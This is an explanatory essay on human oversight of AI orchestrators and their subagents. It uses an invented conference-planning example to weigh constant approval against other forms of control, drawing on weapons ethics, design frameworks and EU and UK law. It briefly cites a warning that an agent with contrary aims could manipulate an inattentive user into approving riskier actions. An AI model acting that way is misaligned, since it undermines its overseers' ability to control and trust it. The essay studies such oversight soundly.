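# Meaningful human control over AI orchestrators and their subagents, and the cost of constant user approval

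## How orchestrators work and where a person can step in

An AI orchestrator is an AI agent that takes a goal from a user, divides it into tasks, assigns them to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Software companies sell orchestrators for programming, research and routine office work. The user no longer has to make most of the small decisions needed to reach the goal, but the orchestrator and its subagents may also spend money, write to people and accept contract terms on the user's behalf without the user reviewing these actions.

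For that reason, many people want such systems to stay under meaningful human control. Control is meaningful when it serves the moral, legal or practical purposes expected of it; a person's mere presence is not enough. Accounts differ on what this requires. One simple answer is constant approval, where the user must accept every action, or nearly every action, before an agent carries it out. But a user who has to read and accept every step takes back much of the work the orchestrator was supposed to remove. After enough requests, the user may also stop reading them properly, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue. How much a person needs to do depends first on how these systems run and where a person can step in.

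### The loop inside each agent

An agent of this kind is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model can only write, so a second piece of software, the harness, carries out the operations it requests. When the model outputs a request to search a hotel site, for example, the harness runs the search and feeds the results back as text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop. The agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and then repeats the cycle. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" as shorthand for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about human-like understanding.

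People can step in through the harness. It sits between the model's text and the outside world, so it can hold a proposed payment until someone approves it.

The loop also means that nobody has a complete list of the actions at the start, because a user usually states a goal and the agent picks the operations as information comes in. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority. Someone who approves at the outset is therefore approving only a goal and a rough route.

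### A request on its way down, and the results on their way back

In an invented example, a user at a company asks an orchestrator to organise a conference for 40 staff on a budget of €30,000. The orchestrator draws up a plan and creates six subagents, one each for the venue, hotel rooms, travel, catering, the programme and the invitations. The subagents use booking sites, email and the company's payment system as tools. This makes four levels, from the user at the top to the tools at the bottom. Each subagent runs its own loop of planning, acting and observing.

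The example is slightly ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues talked to companies in several industries and reported that in mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. Programming was the main exception, since commercial coding tools already create worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The best descriptions of what happens between the levels therefore come from the makers of these tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several.

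The orchestrator writes the message that tells a subagent what to do. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its programming agent Claude Code, states that this is true even when the user asks for a particular subagent by name. The subagent normally starts without the user's conversation, so all it knows about the task comes from that message, standing project files and its own general instructions. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. If the user mentioned at the beginning that two of the 40 staff use wheelchairs, and the orchestrator left this out of its message to the venue subagent, the venue subagent cannot take it into account.

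Real systems have gone wrong at this step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product that answers research questions with a lead agent and several searching subagents. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task.

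An omission can do more harm when the agents can buy things. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes what is usual for the company's travellers and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A person who checked both messages for accuracy would have approved them, because neither contained a false statement.

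When a subagent finishes, it returns only its final message to the agent that created it, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*. It does not pass on its searches, the files it read or the results it discarded. The orchestrator may then summarise that message again in its reply to the user. Subagents can also create other subagents, up to five levels deep in the version of Claude Code that the manual describes, and only the topmost subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. The user of the conference system might read that the venue is booked and within budget, without learning that the venue subagent ruled out a cheaper hall because it misread a cancellation clause.

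This compression is deliberate, because a model can take in only so much text at once, and an orchestrator that had to hold everything its subagents read would soon run out of room. But it also keeps most of the work out of the user's sight. The user receives the orchestrator's account of work done by agents the user never instructed. Claude Code lets the user open a panel with the whole tree of subagents, so the details are still available, but the user has to go and look for them.

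The other change is that several agents can act at the same time. In Anthropic's research system, as its engineers described it in 2025, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish. In Claude Code, subagents now run in the background by default while the user does something else. So while the conference user considers a question from the catering subagent, five other subagents may be working. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can therefore carry on with its part after the agent above it has changed the plan. If the orchestrator moves the conference from May to June, the travel subagent could still be reserving seats for May.

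A reviewer also has a harder time working out afterwards what happened. The reasoning is scattered across the separate records of several agents, and Reid and colleagues warn that no single record contains all of it unless somebody has designed a common log.

### Where a person can act

People can step into this process at seven points. The first is the goal. The user of the conference system sets the number of guests and the budget, and can add authority limits, which restrict in advance what the orchestrator may do, spend, access or delegate.

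Next comes plan approval, where the user accepts or rejects proposed work before it starts. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent may read and research but not change anything until it has presented a plan. The user can correct a wrong idea most easily at this point, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet. The drawback, which Zhou and Zhang identified, is that the plan will change as the agents learn more, and the user approved only the earlier version.

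A person can also decide whether an orchestrator may create a subagent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agent systems, describes "hooks", which let an operator attach a check to a chosen moment in the loop, such as the use of a tool or the creation of a subagent. In Claude Code, the user can bar one type of subagent or forbid delegation altogether. A user might want to do this because an orchestrator can create more subagents than a task needs. The early research system sometimes created 50 for a simple query. However, a user who approves the creation of a catering subagent still knows little about what it will order.

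Action approval is the user's yes or no to one proposed action, such as paying the deposit on the hall. In a hierarchy, the request often comes from an agent the user has never dealt with. Claude Code shows these requests in the user's main session and names the subagent that made them, and the user can refuse that one action without stopping the subagent. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this kind of approval from a "grant", in which the user delegates part of their authority for a whole task under stated conditions. In their account, an approval confirms a single sensitive operation or widens the grant. Most practical systems use both, and much of the disagreement among designers is about how much to use each.

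An agent need not ask for approval at every step. Zhou and colleagues distinguish approval before an action, review after it, and escalation. Under escalation, the agent works alone until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then refers the decision to a person. Zhou and colleagues describe the degree of autonomy as a setting of the harness, which an operator can adjust for each task and each tool.

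The user can watch the agents work and interrupt them. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they can interrupt at any point. Stopping a single agent is straightforward, but when a user stops an orchestrator, the signal also has to reach every subagent below it. If developers have not provided for this, subagents can keep running after the orchestrator has shut down.

The last point at which the user can step in is the review of the result. How much they can fix then depends heavily on what the agents have already done. The user can rewrite the programme if it is still a draft, but if the invitations went out to all 40 staff with the wrong date, the user can only apologise and send new ones.

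### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe these positions as "in the loop" and "on the loop", phrases long used in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it does so by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The organisation also counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited.

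*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" by cause and effect, and argues that the loop metaphor misleads by suggesting a difference in closeness. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent or change it. "The deposit will go out when you accept" describes a gate, while "The deposit will go out in ten minutes unless you object" describes a switch. The two messages may look alike on a screen, but if the user is at lunch, the deposit goes out only in the second case.

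By this test, approvals of plans, subagents and actions are gates, at least where the harness waits for the answer, and watching with the power to interrupt is a switch. Baum and Laux also divide the people on the loop by when they act. Some correct the process as it runs. Others review it afterwards and change how it will run next time. A third group sets the boundaries beforehand and revises them with experience, and authority limits usually belong here. A review at the end of the day counts as correction in time if the outputs have not yet taken effect, because elapsed time matters less than whether the person can still prevent the outcome.

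Baum and Laux make two points that matter for orchestrators. First, a compulsory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, so someone who clicks "accept" 300 times without reading is still in the loop under this definition. They therefore stress that the label describes a person's position and does not show that the person has the information, ability and authority to use it well. Second, the label depends on which process is being described. In their example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Saying that an orchestrator "has a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without specifying which decisions this covers.

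### Three hundred actions

In the invented example, the orchestrator and its six subagents take 300 actions between the user's request and the conference.

| Kind of action | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads information | 240 | 80% | Comparing halls, checking train times |
| Can be undone | 45 | 15% | Drafts, provisional bookings |
| Cannot be undone | 15 | 5% | Payments, sent messages, signed terms |

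A user who approves the plan and then leaves is in the loop for the conference as a whole, but not for any of the 300 actions. If the user must also approve each of the 15 actions that can't be undone, they are in the loop for those, and on the loop for the other 285 as long as they have a real way to see and stop them. If the user must approve every action, they are in the loop 300 times, and 240 of those approvals are to let an agent read something.

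Which of these 300 actions must a person decide for the whole to count as under human control? A person can review the 15 that commit the company with some care, but those 15 depend on the 285 that came before. The payment for the hall is only as sound as the comparison of halls that led to it, and a user who sees only an amount and a name cannot tell whether the venue subagent compared the right things, or whether the orchestrator told it about the wheelchairs. Approving all 300 would show the user each earlier step, but one at a time, from seven different agents, and mixed with many that could not matter.

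## Deciding what human control has to secure

The purpose of human control determines how many of the 300 actions a person must decide. A company that mainly wants to avoid paying for the wrong hall needs different control from one that mainly wants to know who answers for the mistake. Campaigners, philosophers and engineers have built their accounts of meaningful human control around different aims. Applied to the conference, these accounts require between zero and about 15 approvals.

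### A human decision on each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British weapons-law organisation Article 36, gave it an early and demanding form. Article 36 was responding to the British government's promise that weapons would always remain under human control. It thought this promise was too easy to keep, because a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in some sense. The Ministry of Defence had even written in 2011 that an aircraft could legally fire based on its own sensor data, if its control system assessed the legal principles properly.

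Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over "individual attacks", with three requirements. The operator and the planners need enough information about the target area, the reason the system proposed this target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. The operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added, in a briefing for members of Parliament, that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

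Article 36 reasoned that the law of war calls for judgement. A commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and no formula determines when the harm is too great. The organisation argued that such rules have force because people who are free to break them choose to follow them, so people could not hand that choice to software, however much it improved.

For the conference, this would mean that the user decides the 15 payments, messages and contract terms that nobody can undo, rather than giving 300 approvals. For each one, the user would have to know why the subagent proposed it and what follows from it. Setting a budget of €30,000 and making no further decisions would not be enough. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, but objected to a weapon that makes several attacks which each need their own timely assessment. By the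 same reasoning, a contract for 40 hotel rooms is one decision, and comparing halls is not a decision the user would need to make.

The argument may carry over only partly, though, because Article 36 built it on decisions to kill, and paying a caterer's deposit needs no comparable moral judgement. The phrase also soon became less precise. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to leave out the words "individual attacks". The phrase could then refer to control over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. People who ask for human control over an orchestrator often don't specify what that control should cover either.

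### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an account of human control that does not depend on a human decision about each action. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the mental mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to go, so the mechanism does not respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they derive two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

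Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many programs and devices stand between the person and the effect. To explain what "respond" means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. In simplified form, a system tracks a reason R for an action A if two statements are true:

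- If R applied, the system would do A.
- If R did not apply, the system would not do A.

They illustrate the test with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

Suppose the venue subagent books a hall with step-free access. This meets the tracking condition only if the subagent would have avoided a hall with stairs because two of the guests use wheelchairs. If it chose the hall only because it was the cheapest on the list, the user got lucky. The system has to track both the facts, such as whether the hall has stairs, and the user's reason for caring about them.

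The definition leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, not its driver's private interpretation of them. A conference orchestrator may likewise have to follow the company's expense policy even when the user would prefer to ignore it.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving.

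Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so it is outside meaningful human control. The same could happen with the conference. The vendor's engineers may know that the orchestrator sometimes leaves details out of its messages, but assume that users check for this. The user may accept responsibility for the event, but believe that every detail reaches the subagents.

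Neither condition includes approval. Peter Asaro and others had insisted that a person must make a decision close in time to each attack, while Roorda had replied that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance in space and time, without being the immediate cause of the outcome. But they do not accept that current procedures are sufficient. A formal duty to take responsibility is not enough, because a commander would also have to know how accurate the weapon is, how well it can comply with the law in that particular setting, how quickly staff could switch it off and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

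On this account, the user could control the conference without approving any of the 300 actions, provided that the orchestrator reliably follows the relevant reasons and the user knows where it tends to fail. Control then depends on preparation before the task starts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators must check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check feasible. They also suggest changing the surroundings, for example by adding separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A company could similarly restrict the orchestrator to suppliers that allow free cancellation.

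Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, and so can a user who tells the orchestrator to book a hall that two colleagues cannot enter.

### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to build from directly. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues translated them into four properties of a system and the people around it. They believe a system that completely lacks any one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, although having all four does not guarantee it.

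One property is an explicit statement of the situations in which the system may act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this the "moral operational design domain", adapting a term car makers use for the conditions a self-driving function can handle. It covers both what the system is able to do and what it ought to do. For example, if the travel subagent can read colleagues' private calendars to find convenient trains, somebody has to decide beforehand whether it should.

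People and agents also need compatible understandings of the task and of each other's limits. If the user thinks "book" means a provisional reservation, but the hotel subagent's instructions define it as a paid one, the user will get an unexpected bill even though neither side has broken a rule.

Responsibility must also match what a person can actually do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems, which can be written like this:

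ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. In one example, a manager has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations, and so has authority without the ability to control the decision. A conference user who can refuse a payment but cannot see the cancellation clause is in the same position.

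The remaining property is explicit links between the agents' actions and human decisions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to start from any outcome and readily find the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which required only that someone along the chain have suitable understanding.

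All four properties come in degrees, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave the required degree to be decided in each setting. Under these properties, an approval can serve as a link, because it records that a particular person accepted a particular action, but it does not improve that person's ability to judge the action.

### Working with the agents

The accounts so far assume that people direct or supervise and machines carry out the work. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, doubt that supervision suits systems built on large general-purpose models. These systems process information faster than a person can follow, behave unpredictably and often fail to recognise when a task is beyond them. An interface that showed everything relevant would overwhelm the supervisor. People who mostly watch also lose track of the situation and get out of practice,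 which makes them worse at stepping in. Organisations may then respond to poor interventions by automating more.

Tsamados and colleagues call this kind of supervision "negative control", because people only correct the system after something has gone wrong. They prefer "positive control", in which people and machines work as a team, with people contributing throughout. Such a team needs a shared understanding of the task and two-way communication. Its members must also do what they said they would when others are relying on it, and develop conventions by working together repeatedly.

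The user would talk to the orchestrator regularly during the conference planning. The orchestrator might report that a cancellation clause is unclear, and the user might explain that the date could still move. They could then agree that no subagent may change a date without informing the others. This takes more involvement than plan approval, but most of it would not be answering yes-or-no questions.

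The evidence for this approach is thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of human-machine teams, which found that most took place in laboratories, with simulations and computer games. They also concede that research on such teams has focused on performance and offers no clear measures of social and legal compliance. Some of their premises are outdated, such as the claim that these models cannot reason or plan. The approach is also harder to apply to an orchestrator, because the user teams up with only one agent out of seven, and a good understanding with the orchestrator doesn't extend to the catering subagent.

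### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a five-level scale of how much the user does, with each level named after the user's role. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the conference example |
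|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Searches for halls and asks for summaries of their terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks; can edit the agent's work or take over | Chooses the hall while the agents look for hotels and trains |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; may be unable to take over directly | Explains what matters in a hall, then lets the orchestrator choose |
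| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages, supplies passwords, signs off on consequential actions | Accepts or refuses the deposit |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs; can only switch everything off | Reads that the hall is booked |

Earlier scales ranked machines by how automated they were. Tsamados and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At the fifth level, the computer acts if a person approves, and at the sixth, it informs the person in time to stop it. Sheridan later said that the scale was only a way of thinking about the subject, not a guideline. The scale by Feng and colleagues is more useful for an orchestrator because it separates kinds of involvement that the older scale combines, such as giving an opinion on what matters and accepting a finished proposal.

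Constant approval does not fit neatly into any of the five levels. The user is involved in every step, like an operator, but can only accept or refuse what the orchestrator has already chosen, like an approver. A consultant who answers one good question about the hall may influence the outcome more than an approver who accepts 20 proposals. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem of the approver's role. They also warn that an agent with aims contrary to the user's could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to accept riskier actions.

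An autonomy level can also mislead when agents work for other agents. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI, so the orchestrator is the venue subagent's user. A subagent that seeks its user's approval for every step may get it from the orchestrator, with no person involved. A label such as "level 4" does not settle whether approval by software can preserve human control.

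### Keeping the user's agency

Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, looks at the relationship between the user and the system. Delegation is legitimate, in this account, if users can still supervise, revise and judge what agents do on their behalf. Mateescu proposes five conditions:

- **Authorisation:** users decide which activities to delegate and can withdraw the authority. Default settings and broad consent to a platform's terms do not count.
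- **Bounded scope:** the authority has clear limits, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted tasks.
- **Intelligible oversight:** users can reconstruct what the agents did, under whose authority and why.
- **Contestability:** users can interrupt, refuse and revise.
- **Preserved capacities:** users stay practised enough to supervise and judge.

The conference user could meet the first four conditions with few approvals, through clear instructions, a budget, a readable log and cancellable bookings. The condition about capacities extends beyond a single event, because someone who has left ten conferences to an orchestrator may not recognise a bad cancellation clause in the eleventh. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more often tended to have weaker critical thinking, but admits that the survey did not study delegation to agents. The tools may have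 weakened people's thinking, but the association could also arise because weaker thinkers used the tools more.

Mateescu mentions periodic reviews and active confirmations among the possible safeguards. An approval could therefore be useful even when it does not stop an error, because it keeps the user in practice. That only works if the request requires some thought, since accepting 240 requests to read a web page would not teach anyone to judge a contract.

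### Whether tracking and tracing hold up

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that a system respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". This is hard to show for a language model because nobody can simply read its reasons from its billions of parameters, and its explanation of a choice may not match what produced it. Nozick's test partly avoids this problem because it concerns behaviour. A tester can run the venue search with and without wheelchair users among the guests and see whether the choice changes.

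One such comparison proves little, since the same request can produce different results each time. Suppose the subagent picks a suitable hall in all 20 of 20 independent runs. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate it would succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Bringing that upper limit down to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Even then, the tester has varied only the reasons they thought of, so testing can make it likely that an orchestrator tracks the foreseeable reasons, but it cannot verify tracking in general.

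Approving actions one at a time doesn't solve this either. A single proposal doesn't show what the subagent would have proposed in other circumstances, so a user who accepts a step-free hall can't tell whether the subagent took the wheelchairs into account. But approval does bring in the user's own reasons. If the user would refuse a hall with stairs, the user and the agents together respond to the need for wheelchair access, as long as the approval request mentions the stairs.

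Tracing can still be met when a system uses a chain of subagents. The 2018 version requires someone to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it. A user can know that an orchestrator's instructions sometimes omit things without reading every instruction.

The backward link is harder to maintain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss two obstacles. The "problem of many hands" arises when several people contribute to a decision and it is unclear who is responsible. The "problem of many things" arises when several technologies also influence one another. An orchestrator creates both problems. If the hall has stairs, the cause may lie in the user's request, the orchestrator's message, the subagent's search, the vendor's design or the hall's own website. An investigator can identify the cause only if the system has kept the messages between the agents. If the subagents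 come from different vendors, nobody may understand how the whole system fails, which would make even the weaker form of tracing impossible.

### Decisions without control, and who takes the blame

In all of these accounts, a decision provides little control if the person making it lacks the necessary time or information. Article 36 wants the operator to know why the system proposed a target, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. That person lacks control despite being in the loop. The conference user also lacks control if a request shows only an amount and a supplier's name, even if they have an hour to study it.

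The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in this position. A person with little real control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tsamados and colleagues use two accidents to show how little control an operator may have. In the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the people at the controls could neither work out why their systems had failed nor resolve the situation.

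Suppose the venue subagent misreads the cancellation clause, and the company loses its deposit when it has to cancel the hall. The log shows that the user approved the payment. Under constant approval, it shows that the user approved all 300 actions, so the user appears to have authorised every mistake the agents made. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), an overview of the field, links clear accountability to proof that people met reasonable control obligations at the critical stage. A list of clicks is poor proof of this because it does not show whether the user had the clause on screen or any reason to doubt the subagent's reading of it.

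But sometimes the user who takes the blame is responsible, not a scapegoat. If the request displayed the clause and the user had all afternoon to read it but clicked "accept" to save time, the user is responsible because of that choice. The rule that responsibility must not exceed authority, and authority must not exceed ability, helps to tell these cases apart. Before blaming the user, a company should be able to show that the user could have noticed the error and stopped it.

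### From one phrase to four purposes

Critics also object that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings to guide anyone. "Meaningful" may describe the control itself or the person, who might need certain qualifications. It may also refer to what people should control, such as judgements about what is good or fair. The human may be the designer, the operator, the person affected or a government. Control may apply to a model's training data, the information it receives, its outputs or the settings in which people may use it. Two managers could both demand meaningful human control over the conference orchestrator, but one might want the vendor to test it better and the other might want the wheelchair users to have a say in choosing the hall.

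Some supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" accept that it is not yet fully defined. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still have to define the concept together. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, call it a placeholder and set out to give it precise ethical and legal content. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists the elements that Roff and Moyes encouraged states to consider, all of which also make sense for an orchestrator: reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, the chance to intervene in time, and accountability.

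This reply works only if somebody fills in the placeholder. That is easier for one orchestrator than for all weapons or all AI, because whoever sets up the orchestrator can write down who should control what, and for which purpose. Four purposes recur in the accounts above, and they can conflict. For example, a user may want to save money by booking the hall with stairs, but an orchestrator that follows this wish will shut out two colleagues. Legal duties of oversight may add other demands. The table shows what involvement each purpose calls for, and how much the user would gain by approving all 300 actions.

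| Purpose | Involvement it calls for | In the conference example | What approving all 300 actions would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Someone who can recognise a harmful action and stop it in time | A person reads the cancellation clause before the deposit goes out | A chance to catch earlier errors, if the user still reads the requests |
| Keeping someone responsible | A named person who knows the system's limits, accepts responsibility and has the authority to match, plus records that link outcomes to decisions | The user knows that subagents may miss details, and answers for the 15 actions that nobody can undo | More records, but no better understanding |
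| Respecting the user's wishes | Clear goals, consultation where preferences matter, and the right to change or withdraw the task | The orchestrator asks whether price or location matters more | Little, because the user can refuse a proposal but may not see the alternatives |
| Protecting third parties | Limits that the user cannot lift alone, and a way for the people affected to object | The two wheelchair users confirm that the hall suits them | Nothing, if the user overlooks their interests or ignores them |

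## Checking what law and official guidance require

A company cannot decide the purposes of human control entirely for itself, because the law may already require it to involve a person. But the main laws and official guidance in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore do not generally require someone to approve each action of an AI agent. Binding law requires human oversight of certain systems and of certain decisions about people. Official guidance on AI agents covers approvals in more detail, but it is not binding and recommends them only for actions with serious or irreversible effects.

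### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex III does not list organising a conference.

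Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

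Once it applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. According to the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
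- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Nothing on this list requires approval before each action. Someone who watches the system and can stop it might satisfy all five points, but the last is hard to meet with an orchestrator because the stop has to reach all six subagents.

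Article 14's provision on automation bias requires only that providers enable overseers to stay aware of it, and someone can be aware of the bias and still accept nearly everything. The article sets no minimum detection rate, which is the share of harmful or unwanted actions that a reviewer stops. A regulator could still argue that accepting nearly everything is not "effective" oversight, and the coming standards may define effective oversight more closely.

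The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The reason, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. Under the same recital, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate. The legislators chose to require approval every time for this use but did not include that requirement in the general duties.

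A company can also start using an AI system for a high-risk purpose unintentionally. Annex III lists as high-risk those systems intended to evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. If the conference user told the programme subagent to pick speakers from their performance reviews, the company might be using an ordinary office product for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties.

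### Decisions about people

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to orchestrators that handle personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. People affected by such a decision can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the outcome.

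Article 22 therefore protects the colleague affected by a decision, not the user who delegated it. It doesn't apply to most of the 300 actions, because comparing halls is not a decision about a person. The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that member states dropped the change from a draft compromise.

European regulators do not let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "accept" on every automated decision. Their guidelines, which the Dutch data protection authority quotes in its consultation text *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), require oversight that is more than "just a token gesture". The Dutch authority concedes that nobody has fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. It published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data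 Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a subagent's ranking of staff could be an automated decision if the manager who formally decides draws strongly on it.

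The UK now has its own version of the rule. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes how four new articles replaced Article 22 there on 5 February 2026. They turned a general ban with exceptions into a more permissive regime with safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted a detailed test of human involvement under the new law. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

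- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it
- have suitable training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person should do this for every significant decision. The ICO rejects spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. It also doesn't count designing the system as human involvement, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person. This is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which a designer can meet. The guidance is a draft, and the ICO (2026) consulted on it until 29 May.

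The ICO also distinguishes a decision by the system from the automatic application of a rule that a person has set. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the business made the decision. Suppose 60 people want the 40 conference places. If the user tells the orchestrator to take the first 40 who reply, the user has decided, but if the orchestrator ranks all 60 by how much they would benefit, it judges each person separately. A place at an ordinary staff conference probably isn't significant enough to trigger the legal rule, but it might be if promotion depends on training given there.

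### Official guidance on AI agents

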